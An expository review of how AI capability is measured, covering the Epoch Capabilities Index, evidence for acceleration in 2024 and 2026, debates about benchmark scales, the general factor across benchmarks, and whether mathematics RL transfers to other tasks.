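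The index is least certain at the top, where people most want to use it. Its formula never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would require infinite ability. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Anyone fitting the formula has to decide how to handle perfect scores, for instance by clipping them to a value just below 100%. Epoch AI recently adopted a Bayesian version of the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. For example, it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Within days, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the clipping still affects the results.

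### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress among models that were the most capable at release. Their best fit with a single bend placed the change in April 2024, with ability rising 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 units a year after, or 1.95 times as fast. When they ran the same method on simulated data with perfectly steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A bend found this way therefore justifies further investigation but is weak evidence of a real acceleration.

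Epoch AI applied a harder test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It used four measures: the ECI; an index built from mathematics benchmarks; an index built from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML V2; and the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

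Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The other five curved upwards to different degrees, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve will always match known data at least as well as a stiff one, so Epoch AI judged the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process.

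A single straight line did poorly on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started above the older trend and then improved two to three times as fast. By this account, there was both a one-time capability jump and a lasting change of pace. The evidence for the change of pace is stronger, because some smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, predicted individual measures about as well as the pair of lines.

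The cause is also uncertain, because developers changed several things within a few months. They greatly expanded RL, had models write out their reasoning, and let models use more computation on each question. When an evaluator compares a model that answers at once with one that thinks for ten minutes, part of the difference in scores comes from the extra thinking time.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. In this programming test, models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent RL at such conditions. If this is right, the faster progress did not extend even to all of programming. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

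The measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hardest on these fields, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them convenient for RL. We would expect this acceleration if RL had improved models' reasoning in general, but also if it had only made them better at the kinds of problem it included. To distinguish these explanations, we would need equally long records in fields where answers are hard to check, such as legal advice or teaching, and the April study has none.

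Averaging across companies also obscures when each one sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old pace until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and whichever was ahead set the industry's record. Many people credit Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help develop new models, but nostalgebraist suspects it came from the same change to large-scale RL that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

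### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of a breakpoint

Anthropic also looked for a bend in the trend when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the document in which Anthropic reports its tests), describes the method. Anthropic built an internal version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, so the values are not comparable with Epoch AI's. It then split the trend at an earlier model, fitted a line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

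| Model at which Anthropic split the trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slope before the split hardly depends on where the split is. The slope after it more than doubles when Anthropic moves the split from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because the later line then covers only a short period that ends with Mythos Preview. The ratio of 4.28 mostly reflects that one model's score, which was well above the old trend but uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. All three ratios are above 1, so progress clearly sped up, but the table supports no stronger claim than "about twice as fast". Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by its human researchers.

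Later evidence gives a similar figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR saw internal data, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), an outsider, redrew the published graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. The graph has so few models that a jump is hard to distinguish from an acceleration.

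### The fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't require choosing a set of benchmarks. It is the logarithmic penalty described earlier, averaged over tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss describes the raw model before any RL.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and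 about 17% a year after it.

The benchmark measures and the loss oddly sped up at different times. The benchmark measures began to rise faster in 2024, when the loss was still falling slowly, as we would expect if RL was the cause. The loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but the ECI did not speed up with it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR researchers offered in a note of 5 December. They hypothesise that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer output. Benchmark scores would include this difference, but loss would miss it because it measures one prediction at a time.

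The bend may also have a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem around March 2026, so two years of accumulated improvements arrived together. If so, the steep line shows one company catching up, and there is no reason to expect it to stay as steep. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks that anyone proposing a more dramatic cause should first rule it out. gw's explanation seems the better starting assumption, because 13 models from one developer, tested on one kind of text, are too few to establish a new trend for the field.

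### Which claims survive a change of scale

All these comparisons of speed assume that the scale has even intervals, so that ten points near the top represent as much improvement as ten points lower down. Epoch AI says that this is true in theory. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing scale of AI capability has even intervals.

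The ECI's intervals come from the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. If we replace the curve with a straight line, the second rise is about two thirds as large as the first. Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at both ends and that it matched the scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve. We therefore can't determine from the data which spacing is right. The choice changes the broad picture little, but it does affect fine comparisons, such as whether one release was a bigger step than the next.

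Lewis's second objection matters more for 2024. People design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and around the time reasoning models appeared, they produced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Adding these tests to an index shifts its measure of "general capability" towards what the new models do best, which lifts them above the old trend. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which fits this account. The time horizon may have the same problem, since METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends near the point where the two sets meet. WeirdML, a single benchmark that doesn't combine task sets in this way, shows no bend.

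Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because the benchmarks might have become sharper while the index handled them correctly. The split between companies is some evidence against the simplest version of his account. If the scale were only stretched above a certain score, every company's line should have steepened after passing that score, and Anthropic's did not in 2024. The index could still be tilted towards reasoning, which would favour whichever company had trained hardest on reasoning at the time.

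Some claims about jumps, such as that one model is better than another on a given set of tests, require only a ranking, not a scale with even intervals. The ranking can still change with the tests. Astra led Fable 5.1 on the ECI in September but trailed it on Artificial Analysis's index. Measuring how long a model stays in the lead also requires only rankings and dates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had topped the ECI for about a year, and that no later model had stayed on top for much more than three months. By that measure GPT-4 was the most exceptional release on record, although it had fewer serious competitors.

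Stretching a scale smoothly can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, but it cannot remove a sharp bend or a sudden step. It multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The claim that something changed abruptly in 2024 could therefore survive Lewis's first objection, but only if the change really was abrupt. That is uncertain, because Epoch AI's smooth curves did nearly as well as its broken ones. The claim would fail if the scale itself had a bend at that point, which is Lewis's second objection.

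The multiples are the weakest part of the argument. Progress was "two to three times as fast" in ECI points, but that may not hold for other measures. The sevenfold change in loss is a sound measurement of loss, but Lewis compares loss to reaction time in people, where reacting twice as fast does not make someone twice as clever. He recommends debating specifics wherever possible. Mythos Preview produced 21 working attacks on flaws that no other model could exploit under the same conditions, which was a large advance on that test regardless of the scale used.

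### Trends and transfer

A trend line shows when a model came out and how well it scored, but not what its developer trained it on. It therefore can't distinguish Epoch AI's "deep" world from its "contingent" one any better than a single table of scores can. Even a jump could occur in either world, because a developer can buy a large set of training tasks and use them all for one release. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that the index then overestimates their models.

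Tasks from outside the index are a partial check on it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, which compiles the ECI, gave six models tasks from its own work. The six included the two with the highest ECI scores, but none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, so a high score did not guarantee competent work there.

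## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A single index can summarise dozens of benchmarks only because their scores tend to move together. A model that beats another on graduate-level science questions usually beats it at programming and competition mathematics too. One possible reason is that all three depend on a single ability. Psychologists have debated the same idea about people for more than a century, and much of what they learned applies to language models.

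### Spearman's finding about people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, contributed to all the scores. Later researchers confirmed the pattern many times. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between varied tests as 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A single statistical factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

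*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes between g as a statistical pattern and g as a single mental capacity that causes the pattern. The pattern can exist without the capacity, as Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916. Suppose that people have many small, unrelated skills, and that each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about half their skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the correlation between real tests, even though no skill in the example is general.

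According to a more recent theory, mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from books, and so picks up more words. Test scores would then correlate because gains in one ability carry over to others, again without a single underlying capacity. Whichever theory is right, statistical g is useful because it predicts how well people do at school and at work.

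### How to calculate a general factor

Researchers apply the same method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They make a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1. Principal component analysis then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models when the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the weights are all positive and the first component accounts for much of the total variance, it is a general factor.

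The simplest case has K benchmarks, with every pair correlating at r. No benchmark is special, so each gets the same weight, 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1/K times the total of K variances of 1 and K(K − 1) covariances of r, which comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. All the benchmarks together have a variance of K, so the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed results on twelve benchmarks from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. On 6 July 2026, 96 entries had scores on all twelve, and a few models appeared more than once, at different levels of reasoning effort. The average correlation between the benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.79, so the formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or 81%. Zhu calculated a share of 79.4% from the full table. The two figures differ slightly because the component uses the models'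 scores, not their rankings.

It is less impressive for the first component to explain a large share of the variance when there are few benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the first component explains 54% of the variance with twelve benchmarks, 63% with four and 75% with two. Even with two uncorrelated benchmarks, it explains 50%.

To check that a component is not a product of chance, researchers compare its size with that of components from random tables of the same shape. In Zhu's data, the first component had a variance of 9.53 out of 12, while only one random table in twenty had a first component above 1.79. The second component had a variance of 0.91, below the corresponding limit of 1.57, so by this test the twelve benchmarks have one factor.

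Some studies use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis. Factor analysis first sets aside the variance unique to each benchmark, such as the effect of an odd answer format. The percentage of shared variance that a factor explains is not comparable with the percentage of total variance that a component explains, so a study that reports 72% using one method has not necessarily found a weaker general factor than a study that reports 79% using the other.

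### One factor in most sets of benchmarks

Ilić and Gignac ran an early large study of this kind. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where people share open models. They removed the many near-duplicates with a clustering program, then dropped models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. They chose twelve tests, including school mathematics problems and questions about everyday situations. According to Zhu, the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and according to Krakauer, the general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

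The models in that study are now old, but its cautious wording is still appropriate. It used the term "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence" because the models might have shown only achievement, meaning skill that comes from having learned the material. A general factor looks the same whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

Epoch AI compared more recent benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same field, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

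A single factor also explains most of the variation in scores on some tests where people might expect separate talents. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity test, reports scores for 83 models in six domains, and one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance. To check whether reasoning ability explained this, the researchers subtracted the part of each score that they could predict from the model's accuracy on letter-string analogies. One factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance, so skill at these analogies explains little of the pattern.

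*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examines twelve benchmarks meant to measure how well models understand the physical world. Across 51 models, the score on a document-reading benchmark predicted a model's position on the main physical component about as well as the physical benchmarks predicted one another. Adjusting for performance on nine general benchmarks removed roughly half of the agreement between the physical ones. The other half could come from an understanding of physics, or from something else the physical benchmarks share, such as a style of picture.

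A dominant factor is not mathematically guaranteed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for only 47% of the variance, and that three factors describe the results best. Several of the benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while another penalises it for refusing harmless ones. Caution raises a model's scores on the first kind but lowers its score on the second, so developers have to choose between them. Developers want high scores in both mathematics and coding, and face no such choice there.

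### How much comes from release date and size

A general factor can appear even if models have no general ability. If developers improved twelve unrelated skills a little every month through separate work, scores on all twelve would rise together. If release date accounted for three quarters of the variance in every score, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.75, and the first component, which would measure little more than release date, would account for 77% of the variance. Zhu found almost the same share.

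Researchers can test this by predicting each score from the model's release date, subtracting the prediction and repeating the analysis on the remainders. A high remainder means a model did well for its time. Krakauer did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Before the adjustment, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If the benchmarks had only release date in common, the first component could have accounted for at most 78% of the variance before the adjustment. After the adjustment, it accounted for 77% of the remaining variance, so models that did well for their time on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

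Zhu's result is less certain. In a factor analysis with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Adjusting for date lowered the 74.5% to 59.6%, a fall of 14.9 percentage points. Zhu had decided in advance that a fall of at least 15 points would support a date effect of the expected size, and so reported that the test had failed. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no effect or a very large one. When the analysis included only one entry for each model, the fall was 24.1 points.

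*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adjusted scores for model size, using 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models did worse than the average person. For each kind of question, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters, then kept only the difference between the real score and the prediction. The average correlation between kinds of question fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial and happens to be about the same as the average correlation between human mental tests.

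Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion and actually reflected model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and tracked the number of parameters. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities affect scores along S-shaped curves, and the largest factor's share fell to 41%. However, the share was also 41% when Kearns kept the curves but left out size. The curves therefore seem to explain the drop, and adding size made little difference.

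It is also unclear why an effect of size should count against a general ability. If enlarging a network improves its answers to 19 kinds of question, developers may be raising that ability by increasing size. But a larger network can also memorize more of its training text, including text that resembles the questions. Adjusting for release date has a similar problem because, as Zhu points out, later models have better data and training methods, so the adjustment removes real progress too.

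*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how more than 4,000 open models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. In its preferred statistical model, each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly changed, though the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, did. So when a larger model does better on a benchmark designed to isolate one skill, the gain usually comes from the general factor.

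Hardy and colleagues also warn that many of the 4,000 models are modified or merged versions of a few originals. Models derived from the same original resemble one another, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,000 independent models. The warning also applies to Kearns's analysis, which used scores from the same public leaderboard.

### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

The title of Krakauer's paper refers to a decline in the general factor, which he attributes to developers taking different paths. He divided the history of language models into four periods, the last beginning with the arrival of reasoning models, and analysed each separately using the five benchmarks above without GPQA Diamond.

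| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The drop from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% figure comes from only four models. Four rows of data can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run a significance test on that period and offers the result only as a description.

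The comparison between the two middle periods is more reliable. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component fell from 92% to 77%. Each period is short, so general improvement over time can't explain much of the agreement within it. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise after they had all followed one recipe, building larger networks and training them on more text. Saturation could also have contributed, because the small remaining differences between models on a saturated benchmark are partly noise, which lowers its correlation with the other benchmarks.

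Newer data do not suggest a continuing decline. In Zhu's entries, which date from well into the period of reasoning models, the first component explained 79.4% of the variance across twelve benchmarks. The two studies used different benchmarks, so they do not form a single trend. But 79.4% across twelve benchmarks implies a much higher average correlation than 64% across four, and Zhu had 24 times as many entries.

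Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models gaining in one area at the expense of another. After removing the factor from the five benchmarks, he found negative correlations in seven of the ten pairs, with an average of −0.24. However, this method produces negative correlations by itself. The factor gave all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so the five numbers left for each model after removing it must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on some benchmarks must therefore be below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25, almost exactly what he found.

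The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Hard reasoning problems seem to have something in common beyond the general factor, and school arithmetic and short programs also seem to share something with each other.

### What one factor leaves out

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its capabilities index. The first component explained about half of the variance, less than in most of the other studies. The benchmarks were unusually varied, including tests of computer use, video and games. Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores with estimates based on the five most similar models.

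The second component was only borderline significant but easy to interpret. It had positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out a long series of actions, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called this dimension "Claudiness". It describes a model's strengths relative to its own general level, so a model could score high on it and still be better at mathematics than most others.

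Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence that improving one skill does not automatically improve others. Anthropic had focused on training Claude for agentic coding, and without a similar effort in mathematics, the Claude models of the time were not exceptional at it.

Zhu looked for further dimensions in two ways, particularly in four benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu first tested whether those four form a factor of their own. They did not, because comparison with the random tables supported only one factor for the whole set.

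In the second test, Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variance in the four work benchmarks. Describing each model by three factors instead raised this to 81%, a statistically significant improvement. The improvement held only for prediction methods that use weighted sums, which were the most accurate. With methods based on decision trees, the simple average did better.

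The two tests give different results mainly because they use different standards. With 96 entries, a second component must explain about 13% of the total variance to be distinguishable from chance, and the observed one explained less than 8%. A dimension of that size can still improve predictions slightly. It is not specific to paid work, since the three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks. The work benchmarks seem to measure mostly the same thing as the academic ones, plus a modest amount that a single number doesn't capture.

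Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction-following, but lower on the one specific to reasoning about long stories. Different developers made these models in different ways, so something other than the tuning might be responsible. If tuning is the cause, training can improve some skills while weakening others.

### Possible causes of the general factor

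We should expect a general factor in benchmark scores in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers pay for each skill separately, as much as in its "deep" one. Similarly, countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in cycling, because large, rich countries can afford to support both. An analysis of medal tables would find a general factor even though training swimmers doesn't make cyclists faster.

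Adjusting for release date does not rule this out. At any given time, some AI developers have more money, staff and computing power than others and can train their models on more of everything. Their models would then score well for their time on all the benchmarks, which is the pattern that remained in Krakauer's data after he removed the trend. Adjusting for each developer's spending on each skill would be more useful, but developers do not publish those figures.

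Shared training data is another possible cause. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which might make their scores correlate. This explanation works only if models differ in how much they absorb, because data they all share can't explain why some do better than others. The text includes something on every subject, so a model that absorbs more of it will do better on every benchmark. Scores across models would then show a general factor even if the better models had no general ability, only a larger stock of small pieces of knowledge, much as in Thomson's theory about people.

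The same objection applies to the idea of a shared mechanism. Nearly all the models have a similar design and learn by predicting text, so a shared mechanism can explain why scores rise together only if it works better in some models than in others. Size is an obvious possible reason for the difference, and the general factor is correlated with size. This could be because larger networks find methods that apply to many problems, which would be transfer, or because they remember more. Mutualism is another possible explanation. If learning to program improved a model's mathematics and learning mathematics improved its programming, scores would rise together through transfer, even though no single ability was responsible.

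The creativity results fit the deep world somewhat better, because developers have obvious commercial reasons to train separately for coding and mathematics but probably weaker ones to train separately for each of six kinds of creative task. The company-specific component, the effects of tuning and the split among safety benchmarks fit the contingent world better. Epoch AI finds stronger evidence for the contingent world in the large sums that developers spend on specialised data, such as RL environments for particular industries. However, training on that data might still carry over to other tasks.

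Benchmark scores probably rise together for a mixture of reasons. Larger and better pretraining raises nearly every score, through some combination of skills transferring between tasks and training data covering more of what the benchmarks test. Each company then adds particular strengths through targeted training. The correlations between scores are compatible with almost any balance of these causes.

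### What correlations can settle

The correlations rule out the possibility that each language model is a specialist in one field. If some developers had built models for mathematics and others had built models for law, the best mathematics models would not also tend to be the best at law. A table of scores for specialized systems such as Watson and AlphaGo would not have shown these correlations. The correlations also make a model's results on familiar benchmarks a good basis for predicting its results on another benchmark of the same general sort.

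Correlations between benchmark scores don't show how capable the models are. If every model gained 20 points on a benchmark, all of its correlations would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac discuss a proposal to define artificial general intelligence as the existence of positive correlations between abilities, so that a system could have it at any level, as people do. Weak models from several years ago already qualified under that definition. If every model answered every question correctly, scores wouldn't vary and there would be no general factor, even though these models would be the most capable.

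Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general factor. If they do, that would be evidence of ability beyond what developers had prepared for. The choice of benchmarks could bias this check, because the ones on which leading models do badly attract the most attention.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) confirms that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. It also compares ten models' averages on standard benchmarks with their scores on three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average. One of the tests was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a grid, but scores on the version with images correlated at only 0.09 with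 the benchmark average.

In people, Raven's matrices are a standard measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, so this result is surprising if the general factor in models resembles human intelligence. But the result is uncertain, because with only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation above 0.6. The models also did worse with images than with text on all three tests, so the scores may partly reflect how well they could see the patterns.

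More models and benchmarks would make the estimates more precise, but they would not solve the main problem, which is that every sample lacks the models that would best show whether training in one subject improves performance in another. Developers train general-purpose models on many subjects. To learn whether mathematics training improves a model's biology scores, we would need to compare two models that differ only in how much mathematics training they had. Leaderboards contain no such pairs, so researchers have to train them.

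## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

The most direct test of transfer is to train a model further on one subject and compare its scores in other subjects before and after. The model's size and pretraining stay the same, so differences in budget or release date can't explain a change in those scores.

A gain in another subject still may not reflect better reasoning. The extra training may have drawn out what the model learned in pretraining, or it may only have taught the model to put its answer where the grading program reads it.

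### Mathematics training and the transferability index

Many of these experiments train on mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and train further. They compared each with the model its developer had started from, on twelve benchmarks in three groups: mathematics; other reasoning, such as programming, science questions and planning; and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format. To express how far an improvement in mathematics carried over, they defined a transferability index:

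gain in a group = average, over its benchmarks, of (score after − score before) / score before

transferability index = 100 × gain in another group / gain in mathematics

If a model's mathematics scores double, its gain in mathematics is 1. If its scores on other reasoning tasks also rise by a quarter, the gain there is 0.25 and the index is 25. When mathematics has improved, a negative index means the other scores fell on average.

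Models trained with RL consistently had a higher index than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions. The supervised models often had a negative index on tasks that need little reasoning. But the models also differed in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, Alibaba's pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by RL on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained two other copies to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems, one with the larger model's long reasoning and one without it. The results below are averages of the published scores.

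| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, with long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, without long reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

RL on mathematics raised the model's average score in all three groups of tasks, while imitation sharply lowered its scores on tasks that need little reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 29.7 to 40.6 after RL but fell to 21.9 and 23.5 after the two kinds of imitation. The gain in programming after RL on mathematics is what we would expect if the transfer explanation is right.

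The index is an unreliable measure. It uses relative gains, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. The model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, a planning test, before training and 65.4 after RL, and this one gain makes up 87% of the total for other reasoning. Calculated from the published scores, the index for other reasoning is 84 for the RL model and 86 for the model that imitated long reasoning, although Huan and colleagues report 80 and 69. Without ACPBench, the calculated figures drop to 15 and about zero. The index also becomes very large when mathematics scores barely improve, because it divides by the gain in mathematics. The model that imitated solutions without long reasoning has an index of 741.5, the highest of the three, although it improved the least in mathematics.

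The planning gain may not reflect much improvement in planning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same starting model on ACPBench and got 54.3, five times the earlier study's score. After mathematics RL, the scores in the two studies were almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.1. This suggests that the model in the earlier study could already do much of the planning before training but did not answer in the form the test required.

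Huan and colleagues think RL does less damage because it changes the model less. In RL the model practises on its own attempts, so training mostly strengthens what it already tends to write, while imitation pushes it towards another model's wording at every step. They measured how much the network's internal activity changed during training. On mathematics questions, it changed less than half as much in the RL model as in the other two. But on tasks that need little reasoning, it changed only slightly more in the model that imitated long reasoning than in the RL model (38.2 against 36.9), and that model's average score was less than half the RL model's. The size of the change, measured this way, can't be the whole explanation.

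### The same problems with two starting models

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base, and the other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size. They then tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of them, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table shows a selection of the results, along with one mathematics test.

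| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse, calling a software tool correctly | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
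| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

So the training material alone does not determine whether gains in mathematics carry over to science or planning. But the comparison is imperfect, because Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had only its pretraining. Gemma also learned much less from the problems. Its average on the four mathematics tests rose by about 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen. Gemma therefore had little improvement to transfer, and some of its small changes on other tests may be noise.

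Results for a single model don't always agree either. After mathematics RL, Huan and colleagues' copy of Qwen improved from 69.2 to 70.0 on IFEval and by 5 points on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements. Cheng and colleagues' copy lost almost 7 points on each. Both teams used the same starting model, the same RL algorithm and problems from the same collection. Differences in training length or in how the teams ran the tests were enough to turn a gain into a loss, so a change of a few points in one experiment is weak evidence of transfer or its absence.

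### Reweighting strategies the model already has

Cheng and colleagues propose that RL mainly changes how often a model uses each strategy it already has. In their mathematical model, the language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL raises the probability of every strategy that earns a reward on the training problems, without changing their relative proportions.

Suppose a model picks strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. On the training problems A and B lead to correct answers and C does not. If training continues long enough, C disappears, and A and B share the whole probability in their old ratio of 5 to 3, which makes 62.5% and 37.5%. Now give the model a related problem on which it has the same preferences. If only B solves it, and the model always carries B out correctly, success rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C solves it, success falls from 20% to zero.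 In general, with P as the original probabilities,

success after training = P(strategies that training rewarded and that solve the new problem) / P(strategies that training rewarded)

The same training can therefore help a model solve one new problem and leave it with little chance of solving another, even though it has learned no new strategy and its knowledge hasn't changed.

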